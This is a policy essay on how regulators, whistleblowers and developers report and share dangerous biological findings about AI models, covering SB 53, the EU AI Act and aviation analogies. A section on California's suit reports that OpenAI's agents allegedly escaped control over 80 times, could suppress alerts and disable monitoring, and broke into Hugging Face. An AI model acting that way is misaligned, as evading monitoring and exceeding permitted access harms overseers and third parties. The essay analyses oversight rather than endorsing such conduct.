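Agencies could also publish, without revealing any biological details, how many reports they received each year, how many they questioned, how many tests they repeated with a different result, and how many changes companies made in response. If an agency questioned no reports for several years, that could mean that the reports had no flaws or that nobody was reading them closely.

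## Will developers report candidly if the report can be used against them?

Even a competent agency depends on what the developer chooses to tell it. A developer risks a penalty if it lies about a biological finding, but a full description may help a regulator, a victim or a shareholder win a case against it. Neither California's law nor the EU's gives the developer immunity in return for candor. Aviation and cybersecurity laws, which offer some protection to people who report problems, show that protection can attract reports, but not that it makes them more candid.

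### What a candid report can cost

Suppose the fictional developer tells officials everything, including the novices' doubled success rate and the working bypass. The company releases the model anyway, and a year later someone uses it in an attack.

Regulators could use the report to show that the company broke its own safety framework, for example if it had promised not to release a model with that much effect on novices. Victims could use it to prove negligence, which requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. The report would prove that the company foresaw the danger and when it did so. Victims would still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack.

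Lawyers already base cases against AI companies on what the companies knew. Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The suit, which concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than biology, includes claims of negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

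Shareholders could sue even if nobody had been hurt. A company might tell officials that its filters had failed, then tell investors that misuse was only a possibility. If its share price fell when the failure became public, investors could claim fraud. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim of this kind against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had not disclosed a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network.

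The company could also lose trade secrets, such as its test methods and the design of its filters. Sharing them with an agency in confidence does not normally end their legal protection, but a leak would expose them to rivals.

Most of this legal exposure would exist without the report, because victims could demand the original trial data in court. The report adds a dated summary in the company's own words. A company can avoid creating either record by not running the trial.

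### The rules against false statements

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about following their own frameworks. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it also covers the confidential summaries that go to Cal OES.

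The law excuses a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the fictional developer writes that its filters are effective. If specialists had attacked the filters for weeks without success, the exception should protect the company even if a customer gets past them the next day. If the managers who wrote the statement knew of the working bypass, they did not act in good faith. If they never asked the testers what they had found, they might have been sincere, but a court could call the statement unreasonable.

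The rule penalizes misleading statements but doesn't penalize silence. A developer could truthfully write, "We assessed the model's biological capabilities and added safeguards," and tell an official almost nothing.

The EU goes further when officials request information. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A company asked for all its expert transcripts could therefore be fined for sending only the harmless ones, even if every page was genuine. Refusing access to a model can also lead to a fine, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. It is less clear what the Commission could do about an omission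 from a Model Report that a company sent under the voluntary code without a formal request.

Both rules are easier to enforce on facts than on judgments. Officials can prove that a company reported 50 participants when it had 20, but they would struggle to prove that "low risk" was a lie. Facts are also easier to require under the US Constitution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is highly subjective.

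### How a duty to report can discourage testing

A company can avoid both lying about its product's risks and admitting them by not investigating them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes this choice with an economic model in which each company starts out not knowing how dangerous its product is but can pay to learn.

If disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good results and hide bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran a test, so the company loses only some of its sales. If disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests must reveal bad results too, so the test is worth only the difference between the company's average profit when customers know the true risk and its profit when they assume an average risk. That is less than under voluntary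 disclosure, so fewer companies pay for a test. Either rule can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure makes better use of what companies know but leads them to learn less.

The result is the same if companies are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers expect full compensation and stop caring about the risk. The strict liability finding does not carry over to biological weapons, because most victims of an epidemic would not be the developer's customers, and no developer could compensate them all.

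Confidential reporting should discourage testing less than publication does, because customers do not see bad results and sales do not fall. But developers still have to fear penalties and lawsuits.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. In practice, regulators know too little to do so. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not longer. A biological testing law could likewise require a trial with complete novices but not one with people who have a biology degree.

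SB 53 has a weak version of both duties. The quarterly summaries for Cal OES must cover "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to send. A company can be penalized for skipping tests that its own framework promises, but it can rewrite the framework to promise fewer. It only has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU requires testing directly. A legal duty to test creates a record even when a company disobeys it, because the company has to explain why it cannot produce the results.

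Companies can also keep test results out of court, for example by having their lawyers commission the tests and then claiming legal privilege. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, reports that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers to limit liability. Findings about what went wrong then stay secret because they could be evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and says there is no reason AI would be different.

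### A worked example

The fictional developer is considering a larger novice trial that would cost $2 million (all figures here are invented). It sees a 70% chance of a reassuring result, which would be worth $4 million in customers' confidence, and a 30% chance of discovering a serious danger, which would be worth $5 million because the company could fix the model before the danger caused losses. The expected benefit is $2.8 million plus $1.5 million, or $4.3 million, so the trial has an expected net value of $2.3 million and the company runs it.

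Now suppose the company must report a bad result, and the report would add $10 million to its expected penalties and damages. With a 30% chance of a bad result, the expected cost of reporting is $3 million. This lowers the trial's net value to minus $0.7 million, so the company does not run it.

| Rule | Value of testing | Value of not testing | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | +$2.3 million | $0 | Test |
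| Report, with no protection | −$0.7 million | $0 | Don't test |
| The same, plus a $1 million penalty for not testing that officials impose half the time | −$0.7 million | −$0.5 million | Don't test |
| The same, but officials impose the penalty 90% of the time | −$0.7 million | −$0.9 million | Test |
| Report, with a limit on later use that cuts the added liability to $6 million | +$0.5 million | $0 | Test |

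In this example, a penalty as large as California's maximum would get the company to test only if officials catch more than 70% of the companies that skip the test. Even then, the company would have no reason to run a good test, because it could satisfy the law with a small, cheap trial that would almost never detect a danger. Limiting how the results can be used later makes the company want the information, but victims and the state lose an expected $1.2 million.

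Skipping the trial might also be riskier for the company than the table assumes, because a court can find a company negligent for not running a test that a careful company would have run. If that risk added more than $0.7 million in expected liability, the company would run the trial without any new rule. The public has far more at stake than the company. If fixing the danger spared the public $100 million in expected harm, the trial would be worth $30 million to the public before anyone knew the result.

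### What aviation and cybersecurity laws protect

The best-known protected system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up after a 1974 airline crash exposed poor sharing of safety information. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes as a third party. NASA does not regulate pilots, and it removes details that identify people before sharing what it learns.

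According to *AC 00-46D*, an older version of the FAA's guidance, the agency may not use these reports, "or information derived therefrom", in disciplinary action, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and files a report within 10 days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source and records it.

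NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site. AOPA, a pilots' association, says in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to get the waiver of punishment. This is good evidence that the waiver attracts reports. But the total does not show how many pilots would have filed without the waiver, or whether those who filed to get it left anything out.

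The comparison with AI developers is also imperfect. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands, but there are so few leading AI developers that a report on an unusual model could identify its maker even without a name. A pilot also shares the passengers' danger, whereas a developer mainly puts other people at risk. Aviation's separation of reporting from enforcement is easier to copy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a proposal to improve the EU's incident reporting by separating it from liability and creating independent investigators, as aviation does. In California, by contrast, the Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can also receive the incident reports.

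The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies rather than individuals. A company that follows the act's procedures cannot be sued for sharing signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious program's characteristics, with the government or other companies. The information is exempt from public records requests, and sharing it with the government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Agencies may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. The act would not cover a red-team transcript containing hazardous biological information, because the transcript does not describe an attack on a computer system.

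The act remains in force only until December 11, 2026. Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies want Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill, Starks reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A developer deciding whether to report candidly to an agency would have reason to doubt a promise that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

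*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) notes that industry groups and federal officials have warned that sharing could decline if the act lapsed. These warnings are predictions, and the best available figures suggest that legal protection is not enough. Although the protections did not change between 2020 and 2022, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that sharing through the act's automated system had fallen by 93% over that period, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

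### How incident information reached a California court

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI shows how a company's disclosures can become evidence against it. The case arose from the Hugging Face attack, not a biological finding, and no court has ruled on the claims.

California served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state's Attorney General put that admission in the fifth paragraph of the complaint. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts that number with the 27 incidents the company had made public.

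The complaint also uses what OpenAI published voluntarily. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that such reports are risky to publish.

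But OpenAI's alleged withholding of information also hurt it. The complaint accuses the company of thwarting the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's conclusion that "far more is required". OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, has worked constructively with the Attorney General, and is being singled out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

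The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, but the court could count differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost far more.

SB 53 would not have prevented any of this. Its duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", so if a developer reports a biological danger to Cal OES, the report is kept secret but the developer gets no immunity.

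### Immunity and narrower protections

Full immunity would give a company the strongest reason to report candidly, but it could also remove the company's reason to repair a model before release, because the company would no longer fear lawsuits. The fictional developer could report the working bypass, release the model unrepaired, and tell victims, who had no say in the immunity, that its report protects it from their claims. Lawsuits also sometimes expose dangers that regulators have missed.

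Another objection is that the government should not have to make concessions to get information it can demand. This is convincing for facts such as the number of participants in a trial. It is weaker for an expert's suspicion that the trial missed something, because officials cannot demand a suspicion they do not know about.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a conditional version, in which a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. Requiring the company to correct the problem answers much of the case against immunity. But a dangerous biological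 capability often doesn't violate any law, so protection from penalties alone would not address a company's main fear, private lawsuits.

A narrower design keeps the report out of private lawsuits but leaves the underlying facts available. Congress took this approach to road safety because states feared that candid surveys of dangerous roads, made for federal safety programs, would help crash victims sue them. It barred the surveys, and the data collected for them, from court. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) but read it narrowly. A crash report that a sheriff wrote for his own purposes could still be obtained from the sheriff, even if the road department's copy was protected.

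Under a similar rule, victims could not use the fictional developer's report to the agency, but they could still demand the trial data and transcripts and question the scientists under oath. This would protect companies less than the law on critical infrastructure information, which restricts the use of submitted information in civil cases. It would also protect them less than the aviation rule, because officials and lawyers could use the report to find the original evidence. A law that barred everything "derived" from the report would prevent this, but victims might then have to prove that they got each document some other way.

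For biological results, the best compromise is to bar the report as evidence in private lawsuits, leave the underlying facts available to plaintiffs, and keep full penalties for lying. The company should lose this protection if it does not fix a serious flaw by a deadline. Officials should still be able to use the report to order a fix, since that is the main reason to collect it.

### How to find out whether protection works

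Nobody knows whether this limited protection would make developers much more candid. Counting reports would not answer the question, because a company can file more reports while disclosing less in each.

Regulators could require companies to register biological tests before running them, as medical researchers register clinical trials. They could then see how many planned tests each company cancelled or shrank, and whether that number changed after the protection took effect. They could also have outside testers repeat some of the tests and draw random transcripts from each company's files, then count the serious findings that the company had left out of its reports. The comparison should include companies or types of test without the protection, since companies might become more open for other reasons.

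If cancelled tests and missing findings became much rarer only where the protection applied, the limit on victims' evidence would be easier to justify. Otherwise, legislators should end the protection and focus on testing requirements and inspections. As a quicker, rougher test, the government could publish how much companies shared in the weeks before, during and after each of the cybersecurity act's two lapses, which would show whether companies respond to legal protection at all.

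## How employees can report a biological danger

Officials can punish a developer for a misleading report only if they have reason to doubt it. Outside scientists may notice inconsistencies in the figures if a company publishes its account of a biological test, but only a few officials read a confidential account, and they usually have nothing to compare it with. The employees who ran the test know how many novices succeeded, what information the model gave the experts, and what managers left out of the report.

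Those employees can lose a lot by speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

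### Whom California protects

SB 53 addresses both complaints, though only for some employees. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain concerns, and may not retaliate if she does. She must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk
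- the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules, which include the ban on misleading statements

The first ground was new for California. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects only reports of suspected violations of law.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, so a scientist who tests models for help with biological weapons should qualify. Other employees' eligibility is less clear. The Institute for Law & AI says a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in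 *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Employees outside the definition can still use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53.

A covered employee may report a danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES is not among these recipients, although it receives the companies' own reports. Under section 1102.5, she can report a violation of law to Cal OES, but not a danger that breaks no law. The act does not expressly protect her if she reports to a journalist, even in an emergency.

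Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation and report all disclosures and responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any she has accused. Directors may therefore hear of a concern that her managers would have suppressed. But if only six people worked on a trial, the company can probably guess which of them complained, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the act doesn't explicitly bar it from trying to find out. The employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to sue for retaliation under the act. If her worry was honest but poorly supported, she could use the channel properly and still have no such claim if the company identified and fired her.

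If an employee sues, she has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps her because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. A judge can also order temporary relief, taking into account whether her treatment would scare colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

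The California Legislature's text exempts covered employees' reports, like companies' incident reports, from public records requests and lets the Attorney General forward both to lawmakers, the governor and other state or federal agencies.

### What the law leaves out

The most serious omission is that the California Labor Code protects employees but not the contractors and outside evaluators that developers often rely on for biological red-teaming. A virologist at an outside testing firm may be the person best able to see that a company has misdescribed her results, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court to treat her as an employee, but she would find out only after she had risked reporting.

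The danger ground also applies only to risks above SB 53's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The institute worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new risk meets that threshold. It contrasts this with New York's existing whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. For biological risks, the threshold may be a smaller obstacle than the rest of the definition, since an outbreak could easily exceed it. The tester would also need reasonable cause to believe that the model gives "expert-level assistance" and does more than repeat public information.

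The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The employee can also sue for damages and a court order, which is a better deterrent. But neither remedy requires anyone to address the danger she reported. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in if the company has broken no law, and the institute also notes that the act does not guarantee her anonymity or confidentiality when she contacts the state.

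### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects many more people. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, managers, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Someone who reports a breach needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can report a reasonable suspicion or an attempt to conceal a breach, so the directive could cover a report that a test result was understated. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. Unlike in California, she doesn't first have to show a link between the report and the harm.

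The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). The AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025, so for about eight months the directive did not protect people who used the tool to report these breaches, although other EU laws might have covered some of their reports.

People who work with a model's developer can use the EU's AI Act whistleblower tool to send a report and documents in any EU language without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the eligible users. After receiving a report, officials can ask questions through a secure inbox, and the whistleblower can answer anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*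 page. The AI Office also runs a complaints form for the general public. An employee in a hurry could easily choose it by mistake, and it requires a name and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

The directive works through each member state's own law and courts. A tester in Dublin can rely on it if her employer fires her for reporting a danger, but a tester in San Francisco who sent the same report to Brussels would probably have to rely on American law. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, says US insiders may qualify for whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, but need a lawyer to work out whether they do. It advises anyone who suspects a violation to consult one before contacting the SEC.

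### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects whistleblowers at private AI companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect employees who warn of threats to national security or to the public's health or safety. The danger must be "substantial and specific", but the bill sets no minimum number of casualties. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and could win back their jobs and double their lost pay if the company retaliated.

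The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports a letter of support from 22 groups. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the bill's best chance of a vote and note that it also covers contractors, which would close the largest gap in California's law. Both versions will expire if they are still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

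Sayidali and colleagues say that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, but this is true only of dangers that break no law. An employee who reports a false statement or a missing document is relying on the law's separate protection for reporting violations. That protection matters in the most likely biological case, where a company has played down a result.

### One understated result

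Suppose a tester at the fictional developer helped run the novice trial, in which the model doubled the success rate. She then reads the company's reports to regulators. In its quarterly summary for Cal OES, on possible misuse by its own staff, the company wrote that the model gives novices "no meaningful help". In its Model Report for the AI Office, it described the trial but omitted the expert sessions in which the model gave usable advice on a dangerous procedure.

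| | If she works in California | If she works in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Whom she may tell | The Attorney General, a federal authority, her managers or the internal channel, and Cal OES about a violation of law | The AI Office, the national authority responsible or her employer's internal channel, and the public in limited cases |
| What she may attach | Information that supports her concern, though SB 53 does not say which documents she may copy | Documents she reasonably considers necessary to reveal the breach, if she committed no separate crime to get them |
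| What protects her | SB 53 and section 1102.5, with a right to sue | The national law that implements the directive |

In California she should base her complaint mainly on the misleading statement. She would have to show only that she has reasonable cause to think the company misled the state about catastrophic risk, not that the model will cause 50 deaths. The company may answer that its managers honestly thought the doubling too uncertain to mention, and that argument isn't absurd, because the confidence interval starts at 1.04. But she is protected even if the managers acted in good faith, as long as her belief was reasonable.

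The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 helps protect people who attach trade secrets to a complaint. It gives them immunity under trade secret law if they disclose the secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers contractors, but it does not protect their jobs. It does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, which is another reason to frame the complaint around the false statement.

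In the EU, the employee may find it hard to show that the company breached the AI Act and not just the voluntary Code of Practice. Leaving the sessions out of the Model Report breaks the Code, but the Act requires the company to assess and reduce the risk, not to file that report. She could argue that the omission conceals a failure to do so. Her case is much stronger if the company has also given incomplete answers to a formal request from the AI Office, because that alone can bring a fine.

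The directive protects employees who go public if officials have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Employees can go public sooner and still be protected if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. California has no comparable protection for employees who go public.

### Keeping hazardous details out of the complaint

Neither the California nor the EU route requires an employee to send the dangerous transcripts, and she has good reasons not to. SB 53 sets no standard for how the Attorney General stores employees' reports. The exemption from public records requests applies only to reports that covered employees make under the act, so a contractor's letter to the same office would need some other exemption. Sending unpublished technical advice about dangerous agents from California to Brussels might also break US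 export rules. The EU directive excuses a breach of confidentiality only if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the violation she is reporting, and it is rarely necessary to disclose a hazardous procedure.

She can make the case with facts that would not help an attacker. Her complaint could quote the sentence the company sent to the regulator, then give the trial's real figures, the size of each group and the date managers received those figures. It could state that experts judged some of the model's answers usable, and give the number of sessions, the file names and the name of the person who decided to omit them. If she has an internal email showing the decision, she can attach it after blacking out any biological details.

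Officials can then demand the originals from the company. The AI Office can request documents, and California's Attorney General can issue a subpoena. The main weakness of both powers is that officials may not know what to ask for, and a precise complaint tells them. To guard against tampering, the employee could include a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash will no longer match if anyone changes the transcript, and nobody can reconstruct the transcript from it.

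When officials need to judge the advice itself, a biologist from the agency can read it on the company's premises or on an offline computer. The tester could use the AI Office's secure inbox to say which passages matter.

A filter bypass that still works is harder to leave out of a report, because officials may need the details to get it fixed quickly. But an employee can first tell them that it exists, how long the company has known and which engineers can reproduce it. Some officials will doubt a complaint with so little detail, but its claims are easy to check, and the company's records would quickly disprove a false accusation.

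### If the finding is classified

If a US agency had instead paid for the trial and classified the results, the tester could not give them to California's Attorney General or the AI Office. She could tell cleared officials who need to know, including the agency's inspector general. Workers for the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees through their own inspector general.

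Outside intelligence work, federal law protects employees of most government contractors when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general or to Congress. An employee testing her own company's product has no equivalent federal right. If she did the testing as classified work under a government contract, she could gain that protection, and the inspector general may also have somewhere safe to keep the transcripts. But the law does not let her show classified details to anyone without a clearance, so she might be unable to consult an ordinary employment lawyer about the substance of her case.

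Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and anyone authorized to hold classified information can formally challenge its status. An employee who does so must still treat the information as classified until the challenge succeeds. If she gives it to a newspaper because she thinks it was improperly classified, she risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, with up to 10 years in prison for each count. Courts have not accepted a wish to warn the public as a defense. If a report is confidential but not classified, an employee who gives it to the press might lose her job and be sued, but she would not normally go to prison.

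The EU directive doesn't help with classified material either, because it leaves the protection of classified information to other EU and national rules.

### Whether the routes work

No employee is publicly known to have reported a biological danger under SB 53 or through the AI Office's tool. Both allow confidential reports, so some may have been made without becoming public.

The known disclosures at AI companies concerned matters other than biological danger. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation. SB 53 had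 just taken effect, but its new protection for reporting dangers would not have helped her because child safety is not a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove a firing was retaliation, and the shifted burden of proof is meant to make this easier.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from "a company blog post" that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. If he is right, no insider had first warned the AI Office through its reporting tool, which had been open for eight months. But employees had little time to do so, and the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet protect reports about the AI Act.

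From January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymized totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. A low number will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies are honest or that employees are afraid. Regulators could learn more from cases where an audit, leak or lawsuit reveals that a company understated a result. They could ask which employees knew, whether any of them reported it and, if not, why. If insiders had usually reported the problem before it came to light and kept their jobs, the reporting routes would be working. A yearly anonymous survey of testing teams, including contractors, could also measure how many people know whom they may tell and how many have kept a serious concern to themselves.

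## Passing warnings on to other developers and agencies

An agency that learns of a dangerous finding from a developer or one of the developer's employees may be unable to protect anyone on its own. If a filter bypass also works on other companies' models, only those companies can block it there. Health departments may need to prepare for a kind of attack that has become easier. Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the requested sequences, and a warning could help them decide which orders to examine more closely. If someone is already using a model to plan an attack, the police have to find that person.

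The laws on confidential reporting say a lot about who must keep a secret but little about whom to warn.

### Whom officials may tell

California's SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General forward critical safety incident reports and covered employees' reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but it doesn't require them to and sets no deadline. The state health department should count as an appropriate agency. The clause does not mention county health departments, city police, other states, foreign governments or any company, including one whose model has the same flaw. The act neither forbids nor expressly authorizes Cal OES to write its own warning to them. A cautious lawyer would probably advise sending the report to the federal government and leaving further warnings to officials there.

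The forwarding clause also omits the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, the only confidential reports that companies file routinely. The need-to-know rule might still allow Cal OES to show a summary to a virologist at the health department, since the act does not say that readers must work for Cal OES. But the clause lists two other kinds of report, and a court could conclude that legislators left the summaries out deliberately. Cal OES could therefore be freer to share a finding reported by a whistleblower than the same finding in a company's quarterly summary.

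The EU's rules are more flexible. Under Article 78(4) of the AI Act, the duty of confidentiality does not affect officials' existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The article gives them no new powers, however, so they need authority from another law. For example, the EU has an alert system for serious cross-border health threats, but it is designed mainly for outbreaks and similar emergencies rather than for AI models that might make such emergencies more likely. The AI Office can reach other developers more easily because it already supervises them. It can ask each one to test for a certain kind of bypass without saying who found it.

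Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The developer does not have to agree. But the word "regulatory" may exclude the bodies best able to check a biological warning, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, because they test models but do not regulate them.

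### How secrecy changes on the way

A report can gain or lose legal protection when it is shared. The exemption from public records requests in California's SB 53 applies to the report itself, so it should still cover a copy sent to another state agency. It may not cover a new memo that the health department writes about the report. The state legislature answers records requests under a separate law, which the exemption does not mention. Copies sent to federal agencies fall outside the state exemption and come under FOIA.

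A European report sent to Washington could become more secret than it was in Brussels. Executive Order 13526 allows US officials to classify information that a foreign government or an international organization of governments supplies in confidence, and it presumes that a leak of such information would damage national security. Officials normally cannot classify the results of a developer's own trial, but they could try to classify a copy that came from the AI Office. If they succeeded, federal biologists without clearances could not read that copy, even if the developer was free to show them the original.

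Computer security teams often label a warning with one of four colors to show how widely recipients may share it, a system called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the named recipients may read it, and the other colors allow progressively wider sharing. The labels have no legal force and would not block a records request, but they prevent honest misunderstandings about sharing.

### Warnings between companies

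Developers can also warn each other directly. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 covering three kinds of information: flaws, such as ways past a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons. The agreement would cover both the doubled success rate and the working bypass in the invented finding.

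The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list leaves out xAI, Mistral AI and all Chinese developers, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading companies.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks under their information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological questions that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum credits the exchange with improving members' safeguards, but does not say how many warnings they sent, how quickly the recipients acted, or whether any warning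 concerned a dangerous biological test result.

Because the members are competitors, antitrust law limits what they can do together. Exchanging technical details of a bypass carries little risk, since the details reveal nothing about prices or sales plans. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of sharing cyber threat information. Agreeing on a response is riskier. If six rivals jointly decided to delay their next models after a biological warning, their customers could accuse them of restricting supply. To avoid that risk, each company would have to make the decision on its own.

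The agreement also tries to protect trade secrets by letting recipients use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving filters and tests. But a technique for drawing out a model's full biological ability might also help a rival build a more capable model, and the company that shared it would struggle to prove misuse. Members therefore have a reason to describe how a filter failed but say little about how they tested the model.

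The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a duty to report to regulators. The concern is fair, but if the exchange were completely shielded, six companies could know about a near miss that no government knew about. Legislators could avoid this by requiring companies to send a copy of such warnings to an agency that may use them to alert others but not to penalize the sender. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share with governments.

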